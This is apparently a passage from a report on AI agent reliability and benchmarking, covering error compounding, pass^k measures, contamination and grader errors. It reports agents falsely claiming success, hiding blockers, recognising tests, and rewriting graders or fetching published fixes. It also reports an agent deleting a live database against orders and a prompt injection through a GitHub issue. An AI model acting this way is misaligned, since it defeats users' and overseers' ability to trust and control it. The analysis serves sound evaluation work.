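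The trained player in the 2023 ALFWorld test also repeated single commands until its steps ran out, so this fault isn't limited to general models. Harnesses can repeat failed requests too. When a model rejected one of Nanobot's requests as too long, Nanobot sent it again almost unchanged. In the same situation, Goose summarised the history, which cut the input from 64,007 tokens to 8,398, and the run continued.

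A harness can stop an agent that repeats an identical call, but an agent can also stall without repeating one. In another task, Qwen worked out the main restrictions on sharing some data, then kept reconsidering details of the format and never wrote its plan. A step limit would end such a run, but it would also end useful ones. With GPT-5.6 Sol in Nanobot, a limit of 40 requests would have cut off 85 runs, of which 51 scored at least 0.8 and 19 earned full marks.

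Some agents stop before the work is complete. In many harnesses, a run ends as soon as the model replies without calling a tool, even if work remains. An agent may also submit incomplete work. One task in *OSWORLD 2.0* is an application for a DS-2019, a document that exchange visitors need for a US visa. The financial evidence is missing, and the agent can ask a simulated user for it. In weaker runs, the agent submitted the application without asking.

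A final review of the requirements can catch such gaps, unless the agent repeats its original error, as Kimi K3 did with its game console. The model itself can also cause early stopping. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, tends to finish early near its context limit.

### Reporting success falsely

Ivanov and colleagues' agents almost always reported success, whether their solution was good, poor or wrong. The researchers blame uneven feedback. Odoo returns an error for a misspelled field name but not for an order that breaks company policy, so code that runs without errors can look like a completed task. They also suggest, but didn't test, that training on programming encourages this mistake, because passing tests usually means success there.

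Asking the agent to verify its work helps only if the check can expose the mistake. In one Harness-Bench task, a participant had sent a revised CV and, separately, a declaration that was still valid. GPT-5.6 Luna, running in Hermes, downloaded only the CV, recorded the declaration as missing and sent an unnecessary reminder. It then checked the files it had downloaded and found them intact. The record and the reminder agreed with each other, so Luna could have found the mistake only by comparing its output with the participant's original messages.

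A check on another task worked because the mistake was visible. Gemma-4-31B wrote a program to combine customer records, orders and notes, and its summary showed no notes. The model opened the note files, rewrote the program and ran it again, and this time the summary included three notes. It then repeated the run to confirm the results stayed the same, and earned full marks.

Agents rarely make such repairs on long tasks. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, less than 7% of their activity went into recovering from mistakes and repairing them. The best setup, Claude Opus 4.8 with several tool calls per step, completed only 20.6% of the tasks but earned 54.8% of the available partial credit.

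Agents can also fail to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models did this more often than GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this behavior "blocker deception". On most other alignment tests, the new models scored about the same as their predecessor.

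Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce the omissions, but they don't protect users of the same models in other harnesses. Tests may also understate the problem. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was in a test. An unreported obstacle can do more harm than an open failure, because a user who doesn't know that a file is missing can't supply it and may rely on an incomplete report.

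### How mistakes add up over many steps

A simple calculation shows why long tasks are difficult. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability *p*, that the steps are independent, and that a single mistake ruins the task. The probability that all *n* steps succeed is then

$$P = p^n$$

At 99% per step, 50 steps all succeed 60.5% of the time. Now suppose the agent notices and repairs a share *r* of its mistakes. Only the rest do lasting damage, so

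$$P = \left[1 - (1-p)(1-r)\right]^n$$

If the agent repairs 80% of its mistakes, the chance of a lasting mistake falls from 1% to 0.2% per step, and a 50-step task succeeds about 90% of the time.

| Steps | 99% per step, no repairs | 99% per step, 80% of mistakes repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 98.0% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 90.5% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 81.9% |
| 300 | 4.9% | 54.8% |

A repair rate of 80% is realistic for faulty tool calls but not for mistakes in general. Across all six types of mistake in Yao and colleagues' sample, agents corrected 944 of 3,024, or 31%. At that rate, the 50-step task would succeed about 71% of the time. The repair rate may be higher in ordinary use, since the sample contains a larger share of failed runs.

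Assuming that steps are independent can make the estimate too low, because mistakes tend to cluster in difficult tasks. If an agent makes no mistakes on half of its tasks and makes them on 2% of steps in the other half, its average reliability is still 99% per step, but it succeeds on 68% of 50-step tasks instead of 60.5%. Many mistakes also do no lasting harm. Of the 1,400 fully successful runs in the sample, 403 contained at least one mistake.

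It can also make the estimate too high, especially if a developer measures reliability on short tasks and applies it to long ones. If the success rate per step is 99% for the first 25 steps and drops to 97% for the next 25 as the context fills up, only 36% of runs succeed. An agent's chance of repairing a mistake also depends on the mistake. The agent that looked for circuit boards in a fridge could have repeated its search many times, and each empty result would have seemed to confirm that the boards were gone.

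In practice, success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the *OSWORLD 2.0* tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take longer than 163 minutes. Length isn't the only cause, since 44% of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour were also hard for agents. Some of these depend on quick reactions or on judging an image, so an agent can fail even a short task because of one type of step.

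### Damage beyond the task

The mistakes described so far cause the agent to fail its task. An agent with access to real systems can also destroy or expose things unrelated to its goal.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that lets people develop software by describing it in ordinary language. By his account, he had told the agent to make no further changes without permission. The agent deleted the application's live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrote that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

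Lemkin's instruction made the deletion less likely, but the agent could still carry it out. Separate databases remove that ability, although an agent whose job is to update live records still needs permission to change them. Backups are therefore still necessary, along with a way to restore them that doesn't depend on the agent's advice.

Outsiders can also redirect an agent by hiding instructions in material it reads, an attack called prompt injection. The user's request and the contents of a web page or email reach the model as text in the same context, and the model may follow either. The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this in May 2025 with an agent connected to GitHub. The attacker posted an issue in a public project, with instructions in its text. When the user asked the agent to look at the project's issues, it followed the instructions, read the user's private projects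 and published information from them.

Developers train models to ignore such instructions, but training can't guarantee that a model will ignore every new wording. A harness can give firmer protection by keeping an agent that reads untrusted text away from private data, or by blocking it from sending data out. Either restriction also rules out some useful work, such as answering an outsider's email with information from internal files.

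An agent can go beyond what its user allowed even without an attacker. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, one agent uploaded a project without removing a file that contained a secret access key. Another filled the disk by downloading 372 MB of audio when only about 398 MB was free. A third repeatedly forced the office program LibreOffice to close and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 also bypassed the visible interface on about a third of tasks, for instance by reading a web application's hidden data. This is sometimes just an efficient shortcut, but it can also skip a warning or restriction built into the interface. Agents under evaluation have also pursued higher test scores by means their developers had forbidden.

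A harness can require a person's approval before the agent deletes, pays for or publishes anything. But the person has to understand what they are approving, and frequent requests make careless approval more likely. Answering them also uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

### What a classifier can get wrong

A fine-tuned classifier makes mistakes too, but it can only choose among fixed outputs. ConfliBERT may label a kidnapping as a bombing, but it can't delete data from the Global Terrorism Database. Instructions hidden in an incident report might change its answer, but only to another combination of the nine permitted types. Because it answers in one call, it can't carry a mistake from one step to the next, although it may make the same mistake on thousands of similar cases.

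The harm then depends on what other software does with the label. At Lease End, a misread text message led only to a mistaken reply. A label could cause serious harm if it automatically blocks a payment or rejects an application. But with six categories, a developer can list every action the classifier could trigger and test each one, which nobody can do for an agent with a shell. Giving the agent a few narrow tools instead makes its possible actions easier to check but limits the work it can do.

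## How reliably does an agent repeat a success?

Suppose two agents each succeed on 80% of their attempts. The first always solves the same 80 out of 100 tasks and always fails the other 20. The second has an 80% chance of success on each attempt at any task. A benchmark that runs each task once gives both about the same score. But the first agent's owner can find the 20 failing tasks and give them to a person, whereas the second agent may fail today on a task it solved yesterday. If both try every task five times, the first solves 80% of the tasks on all five attempts, and the second about 33%.

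Real agents fall between these extremes. On bookkeeping tasks for construction firms, the agent with the highest success rate got 67% of its attempts right but solved only 38% of the tasks on all five attempts. Newer models succeed more often and estimate their overall success rate more accurately, but are only slightly more consistent.

### Measuring repeated success

Two common measures have similar names. pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in *k* attempts, and pass^k is the share it solves on all *k*. If the agent solves task *t* with probability *p*ₜ on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the expected values over *T* tasks are

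$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-p_t)^k\right], \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t^k$$

The second agent has a pass@5 of 0.9997 and a pass^5 of 0.8⁵, or 0.33. For the first agent, both are 0.80. pass@k is useful when a reliable check can identify a successful attempt, as the compiler and reference program did for Trainium kernels. pass^k is more useful when every attempt takes effect, as when an agent issues refunds.

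Under these assumptions, any agent that averages 80% has an expected pass^5 between 0.33 and 0.80, the values for the two agents. An agent near 0.33 could fail on almost any task, while the failures of one near 0.80 are concentrated in particular tasks.

Outcome consistency measures how often an agent gets the same result on the same task:

$$\text{outcome consistency} = \frac{(2\hat{p}_1-1)^2+(2\hat{p}_2-1)^2+\dots+(2\hat{p}_T-1)^2}{T}$$

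Here *p̂*ₜ is the share of attempts at task *t* that succeeded. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The first agent therefore scores 1, and the second scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36. Because consistent failure scores as high as consistent success, the measure means little without the agent's accuracy.

Running only a few attempts per task also makes an agent look more consistent than it is. With five attempts per task, the second agent would succeed all five times on about a third of the tasks by luck. Each of those tasks would contribute 1, and the agent's measured score would average 0.49 instead of 0.36.

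### Four kinds of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) applied these ideas to 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They took four dimensions of reliability from the engineering of aircraft, nuclear plants and other dangerous systems, and defined twelve measures for them.

An agent can be consistent in its outcomes, the steps it takes and the resources it uses. To compare the steps in two runs, the researchers checked whether the agent used the same kinds of action in similar proportions and in the same order. They also measured how much cost, time and similar quantities varied between runs. Taking different steps makes an agent's work harder to audit, but it isn't always a fault. The agent may need another route when a website is down, for example.

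Robustness compares accuracy under changed conditions with normal accuracy:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy under changed conditions}}{\text{normal accuracy}},\ 1\right)$$

The researchers had GPT-4o reword each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The harness made some tool calls fail and changed the format of the tools, for example by renaming `flight_number` to `flightNumber` or giving the time as 2:00 PM instead of 14:00.

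Predictability concerns the agent's own estimate of its success. After each task, the researchers asked the agent for its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration compares confidence with results:

$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1-\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\left|\bar{y}_b-\bar{c}_b\right|$$

Each group *b* contains *n*_b of the *N* attempts, all with similar confidence. The group's average confidence is *c̄*_b, and its success rate is *ȳ*_b. Discrimination is the probability that a successful attempt received higher confidence than a failed one, so assigning confidence at random gives 0.5. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers to check.

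Safety has two parts. Compliance, *S*_comp, is the share of tasks on which the agent broke none of the stated rules. Harm, *S*_harm, is 1 minus the average severity of the violations, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. The combined score is

$$S = 1-(1-S_{\text{comp}})(1-S_{\text{harm}})$$

The overall reliability score averages the other three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out because an average could hide a rare disaster.

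The researchers used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and they used the 26 tasks left after excluding faulty ones. Each agent attempted every task five times.

They set the temperature to zero where they could. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next token, and at zero the model always picks the most probable one. Runs still differ, because a provider processes many customers' requests together and may add the same numbers in a different order. Srivastava explains that the resulting rounding differences can change a tool call or one of its inputs. Everything the agent does afterwards may then differ too.

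### What improved, and what barely did

The study's scores are on its website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which has separate pages for GAIA and for Claude 3 Haiku (a small model from 2024), GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on τ-bench. The table compares these three models.

| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
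| τ-bench | Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| τ-bench | GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| τ-bench | GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| GAIA | Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| GAIA | GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| GAIA | GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.99 |

Calibration improved most clearly. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku's confidence was off by an average of 67 points, and GPT-5.5's by 11. Compliance with rules also rose sharply after the earliest models. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule on nearly two-thirds of the airline tasks and GPT-5.5 on about 6%. Across all the models, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

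GPT-5.5's combined safety score is 0.96, but its harm score of 0.40 means that its remaining violations had an average weight of 0.60, more than the 0.5 for medium severity. A company that looked only at the combined score could miss how severe they were.

GPT-5.5 was nearly twice as accurate as GPT-5.2 on GAIA, but its outcome consistency was only slightly higher, at 0.60 compared with 0.58. Like agents generally, GPT-5.5 varied more in the order of its actions than in the kinds of action it used. Its resource score of 0.61 on GAIA means that cost, time and similar quantities typically varied by about half their average between runs of the same task.

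Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. These agents' confidence now matches their overall success rate more closely, but it doesn't reliably show which answers are wrong. A company that wanted people to check only the doubtful answers would need a reliable way to identify them.

Rewording tasks lowered the agents' accuracy more than technical faults did. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tool calls failed, and all kept at least 91% when formats changed. When the questions were reworded, they kept between 66% and 100%. Rewording the airline requests had a smaller effect, perhaps because an airline agent has only a few possible actions, while an agent that misreads a research question can end up on entirely different websites.

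The fault test was mild, however. The software selected 20% of calls to fail, but according to the published pseudocode, it retried each one up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70% on successive retries. Only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would have returned a fault to the agent.

### Why weak models can look consistent

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to approach a task, so their runs differ more. The formula for outcome consistency offers another explanation. If an agent's average accuracy is *a*, its outcome consistency can't be lower than

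$$(2a-1)^2$$

An agent that nearly always fails must therefore score fairly high on consistency. Given their accuracies on GAIA, the lowest possible score is 0.55 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.07 for GPT-5.5. The researchers designed their measures to be independent of accuracy, but this one isn't entirely. Comparing small and large models of similar accuracy would show how much of the difference in consistency remains. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 allow a fairer comparison because their accuracies on GAIA are about equally far from 50%. Their consistency is almost the same.

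The study also used only one harness for each benchmark, and another could change the results. Setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be in use, since some need a higher temperature to reach their best accuracy. Reasoning models ran at their default settings because users can't set their temperature.

GPT-4o judged the rule violations in the Princeton results, and a model judge can miss violations. Ye and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash full transcripts of agents' work on their office tasks, along with the grading program's code. Gemini missed 12 of 27 safety violations that rule-based checks had found, and human reviewers agreed with the checks on all 12. Across 14 models, it missed 37 of 96. GPT-4o judged different tasks under different rules, so we can't use these figures to correct the Princeton results, but they suggest that the true violation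 rates could be higher.

### Would a more capable model solve the problem?

Agents with the same accuracy can differ in reliability. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks that its owner can find and exclude, while another fails on a different set each time. One objection to measuring reliability separately is that a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect model, which would always succeed and could correctly report 100% confidence, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that people keep designing harder ones.

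How far the objection holds depends on the agent's accuracy. At 80% accuracy, expected pass^5 can be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.80, so accuracy is a poor guide to it. At 99%, the range is only 0.95 to 0.99, so measuring pass^5 separately adds little. An agent that handles a narrow, easy task may already be that accurate, but most agents aren't on the harder work that makes general agents attractive.

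Ye and colleagues' results for newer models support the researchers' reply. The table shows their 161 office tasks, each attempted three times.

| Model | pass@3 | pass^3 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 70.8% | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.3% | 75.2% | 16.1 |
| GLM-5 Turbo | 73.9% | 57.1% | 16.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 83.2% | 65.8% | 17.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.8% | 60.2% | 15.6 |
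| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.3% | 62.9% | 21.4 |

Each newer model was more dependable than the older one, solving more tasks on all three attempts. But the share of tasks solved at least once rose faster, and much of the progress was on tasks that the models could now solve only some of the time. A developer who ran GPT-5.6 Sol once on each task would see some successes that a second or third run would not repeat.

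### Repeated runs under ordinary conditions

Srivastava's bookkeeping test gives a similar result for three open models. Each attempted 40 tasks five times at temperature zero.

| Model | Average success | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 67% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54% | 40% |
| Qwen3-235B | 45% | 30% |

DeepSeek has the highest average success rate, but Qwen2.5 solved slightly more tasks on all five attempts. With 40 tasks, that difference isn't meaningful. DeepSeek's fall from an average of 67% to a pass^5 of 38% is more informative, because it compares the same model on the same tasks. If all the tasks had been equally hard for DeepSeek, its pass^5 would have been about 0.67⁵, or 14%, so its failures were partly concentrated in particular kinds of work.

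All three models passed every attempt at the six payroll tasks. On the eight project-accounting tasks, DeepSeek succeeded 78% of the time but solved only a quarter of them on all five attempts. On billing tasks, it succeeded 37% of the time and solved none on all five attempts. On this evidence, a firm could consider an agent for payroll checks after testing it on more than six cases, and keep people on billing. The firm couldn't choose tasks by how easy they look, because decisions on withholding payments over insurance certificates take a person less than five minutes, yet no model got any of them right on all five attempts.

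These were open models, and Srivastava tested no leading commercial ones. Volvo's agents, which ran on commercial models, were much more consistent on prescribed touchscreen tests, where repeated runs disagreed on 2% to 9% of tasks. Consistency also varied by input in Ye and colleagues' tests. Of the tasks agents solved at least once, they solved about half in all three runs for documents and images, but only 37% for video.

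Ye and colleagues also tested agents with unreliable online services. They gave each call a fixed chance of a problem, usually an error message and otherwise a delay of a few seconds. When they raised that chance from zero to 60%, Claude Opus 4.6's pass@3 fell by about 4 points, to 77%, but its pass^3 fell from 70.8% to 56.5%. The worst-affected model's pass^3 fell by 24 points.

This is compatible with the strong fault scores in the Princeton study, because Ye and colleagues' agents met far more errors, and a robustness score based on average accuracy doesn't show whether the same tasks succeed every time. Developers should therefore repeat each task at the failure rate the agent will meet in practice.

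### What a fixed model can guarantee

A fine-tuned classifier running on its owner's computers avoids most of this variation. Its weights don't change, it answers in one call, and the owner controls the software that runs it. Small rounding differences can change its answer only when two labels are almost tied. A repeated answer can still be wrong, but the error is easier to reproduce and study.

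The owner can also measure the classifier's error rate on a random sample of real cases. If it gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, its true error rate is probably between 3.8% and 6.5%. That estimate applies only while new cases resemble the sample. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that any reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions and evidence from the exact system in use.

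A frozen model can fail when its inputs change, as when the fine-tuned anxiety classifier was given posts that didn't name the condition, or Visa's model had to handle new merchants. It can also fail when the correct answer changes but the input stays the same. If an airline tightens its refund policy, a classifier trained on old decisions will keep approving refunds that are no longer allowed. Its perfect consistency would make the problem worse, because it would repeat the mistake on every such request.

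An agent can receive a new policy in its instructions, but Pan and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts of a system after any change to its prompt, model, tools or workflow. An agent has more of these parts than a classifier, and outside companies control some of them. The agent's owner can freeze an open model and its harness, but not the websites the agent visits.

### When nobody checks the output

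How reliable a system must be depends on whether someone can catch its mistakes before they do harm. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish tools that help a person, such as programming assistants, from those that act on their own, such as customer-service chatbots. A programmer can reject a bad suggestion. But nobody corrected Air Canada's chatbot when it wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. He bought a full-price ticket, and a tribunal in British Columbia later ordered the airline to pay damages.

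If an agent's accuracy is *a* and a reviewer catches a share *d* of its errors, the share of cases that end up wrong is

$$(1-a)(1-d)$$

If an agent is 80% accurate and a reviewer catches 90% of its errors, 2% of cases end up wrong. Without the reviewer, the agent would need 98% accuracy for the same result. Even that may be too low for a recurring job, because an agent that completes a weekly reconciliation correctly 98% of the time has a 35% chance of completing a year without an error.

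Review also reduces the savings. Srivastava argues that an agent that codes invoices correctly 80% of the time may be worse than none, because someone has to find the wrong 20%. If the reviewer checks every invoice and redoes the wrong ones, the agent saves time only if checking an invoice takes less than 80% of the time needed to code it by hand. Checking an account code against an invoice may be quick, but checking a research report may take nearly as long as writing it. If the agent always failed on the same recognisable kinds of invoice, the reviewer could check only those.

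Some steps may need a person's approval no matter how accurate the agent is. In Srivastava's tests, agents had to prepare payments and then stop for approval. An agent that made the payment itself failed the test, even if the payment was correct. None of the three models broke this rule.

Removing the reviewer also requires much more evidence than five runs per task provide. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 100 cases, a developer needs about 300 randomly chosen cases with no failures. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 takes about 3,000. At the 63 cents per run that Claude Opus 4.6 cost in Ye and colleagues' tests, the smaller test would cost about $190 and the larger about $1,900, and the developer might have to repeat the test after each change to the system. Running a classifier on the same cases would cost almost nothing, but someone must first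 establish the right answers for either system.

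## When can a benchmark comparison be trusted?

Published comparisons of agents and fine-tuned models can wrongly favor either one. An agent's score is inflated if the test answers were in its general model's training data or if it finds them online. A fine-tuned model is usually tested on cases from the same collection as its training data, which inflates its score too. Faulty tasks, unequal settings and chance can each change a result by more than the gap a study reports. A team gets the most trustworthy comparison by testing both systems several times on recent cases from its own work, with the same information for each.

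### Answers in the training data

General models train on large amounts of public text, including many benchmarks. This contamination lets a model recall an answer instead of working it out. Outsiders can rarely inspect the training data, but they can test for contamination by withholding something the model needs for the task and checking whether it still succeeds.

Memon, Jhaveri and colleagues (2026) did this in *LuthorSQL* with questions that call for an SQL database query. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the question and the name of the database, but no tools and no schema (the list of tables and columns). A model that had never seen the database could only guess the column names. The last column of the table shows Opus's results as an agent that could explore the database.

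| Question set | Right result, no schema | Reference query reproduced | Right result, with database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider-Realistic | 94.7% | 92.3% | 92.7% |
| KaggleDBQA | 79.5% | 53.0% | 76.2% |
| BIRD, training questions | 79.3% | 48.3% | 80.2% |
| BIRD Mini-Dev | 86.2% | 58.4% | – |

Opus did about as well without the database as with it. It reproduced 48% to 92% of the reference queries word for word, including each dataset's way of abbreviating table names. In a second probe, it received only the first half of a question. It completed 77 of 100 BIRD training questions word for word when the prompt named the dataset, but only 8 when it didn't.

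This shows that Opus has memorized material from the benchmarks, but not that its accuracy depends on it. To test whether it does, Memon and colleagues had another model rename every table and column in eight databases and reword the questions. On 177 of these questions, the Opus agent scored 72.9%, compared with 72.3% with the original names. They also built eight databases from data published after Opus's training ended, such as earthquake records and results from the 2026 World Cup. The agent answered 97.4% of 227 new questions correctly.

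Neither test measures how much memorization raises scores on the old benchmarks. Opus could still remember the structure of each query, which renaming doesn't change. The new questions were easier than BIRD's and often named the relevant column. Language models had also removed 13 of them as faulty, and counting those as wrong answers lowers the score to 92.1%. But the tests show that an agent with a database tool can do this work without having seen the answers, which the public benchmarks alone couldn't show.

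### Answers the agent can look up

Developers have already solved the problems in SWE-bench Verified, so the solutions are on GitHub. When Liu and Han allowed web access in the first runs of their harness experiment, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 trials (71%), while Claude models did so in 4 of 445.

When the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the fix online, they passed 96% of the time, against 71% in trials that never used the network. The tasks in the two groups may have differed in difficulty, so the lookups may not explain the whole 25-point gap. But most of the harness differences Liu and Han wanted to measure were under 5 points, so even part of that gap could distort them. They discarded every result from runs with web access and blocked the agents' connections to everything except the model and a store of software packages.

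Even with the web blocked, agents can pass a benchmark task without doing the work it is meant to test. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read hundreds of trajectories and collected cases from other evaluators. Some agents had found the solution in the later history of the code they were working on. Others had returned fixed values instead of computing them, or changed the grading program so that it reported success. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes a task in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to reproduce a result by running code. The model instead found the answer in the benchmark's online dataset, and noted that the dataset was for benchmarking AI agents.

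These shortcuts are visible in the agent's trajectory but not in its pass or fail result. They favour the agent, because a classifier that answers in one call can't search for anything. But searching the web is legitimate in most jobs, and an agent tested without it may do worse than it would in use. It is better to leave search on and choose tasks whose answers nobody has published.

### Faulty tasks

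An agent can also fail because the task itself contains an error. In 2025 Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues left those out. Kirgis and colleagues audited the same 50 tasks before they knew of that work and found errors in 25. In nine, the expected actions broke the policy the agent had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

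When Kirgis and colleagues removed these tasks, the share that agents solved on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged over 13 models. On average, agents must therefore have solved only about 1.6% of the removed half on all five attempts.

They had looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed, or that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones. This is a good way to find correct work that the benchmark marks as wrong, but it can miss wrong work that passes. *Veritas* (2026) found that wrong work can pass in τ²-bench, a later version. On 24 airline tasks, the reference solution changes nothing in the database, so an agent that does nothing gets the same result as one that handles the request correctly.

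Two easy checks catch many such faults. The reference solution should pass, and an agent that does nothing should fail. When *Veritas* applied the first check to 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, the reference solution failed 22 of them, which the paper attributes to problems in its own test environment. Human review is still necessary. Reviewers for *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) read all 580 newly generated tasks and had to correct 101.

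Random errors in the reference answers usually lower both systems' scores and make the gap between them look smaller. Consistent errors favour the fine-tuned model, because it trained on answers from the same annotators and may have learned to repeat their mistakes. That advantage is real only if the company wants its existing labelling habits to continue.

### Differences due to chance

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, 2026) ran twelve setups ten times each on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. Each setup's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, even though nothing changed between runs. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored between 21.4% and 26.4% in one harness. A researcher who ran that setup once before and once after a change that had no effect could easily report a 3-point improvement.

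An average score can also stay steady while results on individual tests change between runs. In *AgentLens* (2026), 16 of 32 programming tests changed outcome over five identical runs, although the overall score had a standard deviation of less than 1 point out of 100.

How small a gap a test can detect depends on the tasks on which the two systems disagree. Suppose that, out of *N* tasks, the first system alone solves *b* and the second alone solves *c*. If *b* and *c* are fairly close, the gap and its standard error are approximately

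$$\text{gap} = \frac{b-c}{N}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{N}$$

A study has about an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2.8 standard errors. In Liu and Han's first round, running the same model in two harnesses gave different outcomes on about 14% of tasks. The table applies these figures to their two sets of tasks.

| Tasks | Disagreements | Standard error | Gap needed | Largest possible gap |
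|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 6 | 5.4 points | 15 points | 13 points |
| 445 | 62 | 1.8 points | 5 points | 14 points |

Even if all six disagreements favored the same system, the gap would be too small for a study with 45 tasks to detect reliably. Liu and Han's exact calculation gives the same result. By that calculation, a study would detect a 13-point gap on 45 tasks only about half the time, and a 5.2-point gap on the larger set four times in five.

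Scores often differ more between an agent and a fine-tuned model than between two harnesses, so a small test can still show which system is better when the gap is large, as in the comparison on Trainium kernels. But it can't show that two systems with nearly the same score are equally good.

Repeating the runs helps, but detecting a small gap takes many repeats. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues' analysis implies about 9 runs to detect a 2-point gain and about 36 to detect a 1-point gain. Repeats reduce only the noise between runs, so a team that runs 50 tasks twenty times still knows little about how the agent would perform on other tasks.

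Choosing the best of many versions also produces a false gain. Memon and colleagues tried about eleven ways of having language models choose between candidate queries. The best raised accuracy by 2.01 points, but by only 0.29 points on questions they had set aside. Either side of a comparison can benefit from this, since developers choose among prompts for an agent and among training runs for a fine-tuned model. The remedy for both is a final test set that nobody uses until the design is complete.

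### Errors by the grader

A program can grade a classifier by comparing its labels with the correct ones. Much of an agent's work has no single correct form, so researchers often have another language model judge it. *MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared such a judge with people on 970 checkpoints from tasks in apps such as Slack and Instagram. The judge and the people disagreed on 82 of them (8.45%). In some cases the judge had penalised the agent for using an unexpected tool, even though the work succeeded.

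Small error rates matter more when a task has several checkpoints. These tasks had 5.6 on average, so if the judge's errors were independent, about 39% of tasks would have at least one misjudged checkpoint.

Other judges have done better. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a judge agreed with people on 95.7% of the criteria for mobile phone tasks. Agreement can't be perfect, because people also disagree with one another. The annotators in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) gave the same verdict on a run's success 88.4% of the time before discussing it. Agreement also depends on what is being judged. In *EVIDENT* (2026), judges and people rarely disagreed about whether an agent had completed its task, but disagreed more often about whether it had the evidence for its answer.

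To see how these errors affect a comparison, let *p* be a system's true success rate. If the judge rejects a share *α* of successes and accepts a share *β* of failures, the measured rate is

$$m = p(1-\alpha) + (1-p)\beta$$

If *α* and *β* are the same for both systems, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (1 − *α* − *β*), so the better system still leads, but by less. The comparison can mislead when the judge's error rates differ between the systems. Suppose both truly succeed on 70% of tasks, but the judge rejects a tenth of the agent's successes because the agent took an unusual route. The agent then scores 63%, and the fine-tuned model appears to lead by 7 points.

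Automated grading has its own errors. *Measuring the Checker* (2026) put 7,384 detectable faults into programs for graphics chips and ran a benchmark's official check on them. The check missed 1,248, about one in six. It missed 78.6% of the faults in numerical precision, because it tolerates small differences from the right answer. An agent that can run such a check repeatedly may benefit more from these gaps than a model that answers once, since it can keep changing its program until it passes. Automated checks can also be too strict. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug that made one benchmark underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%.

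### Unequal information, settings and budgets

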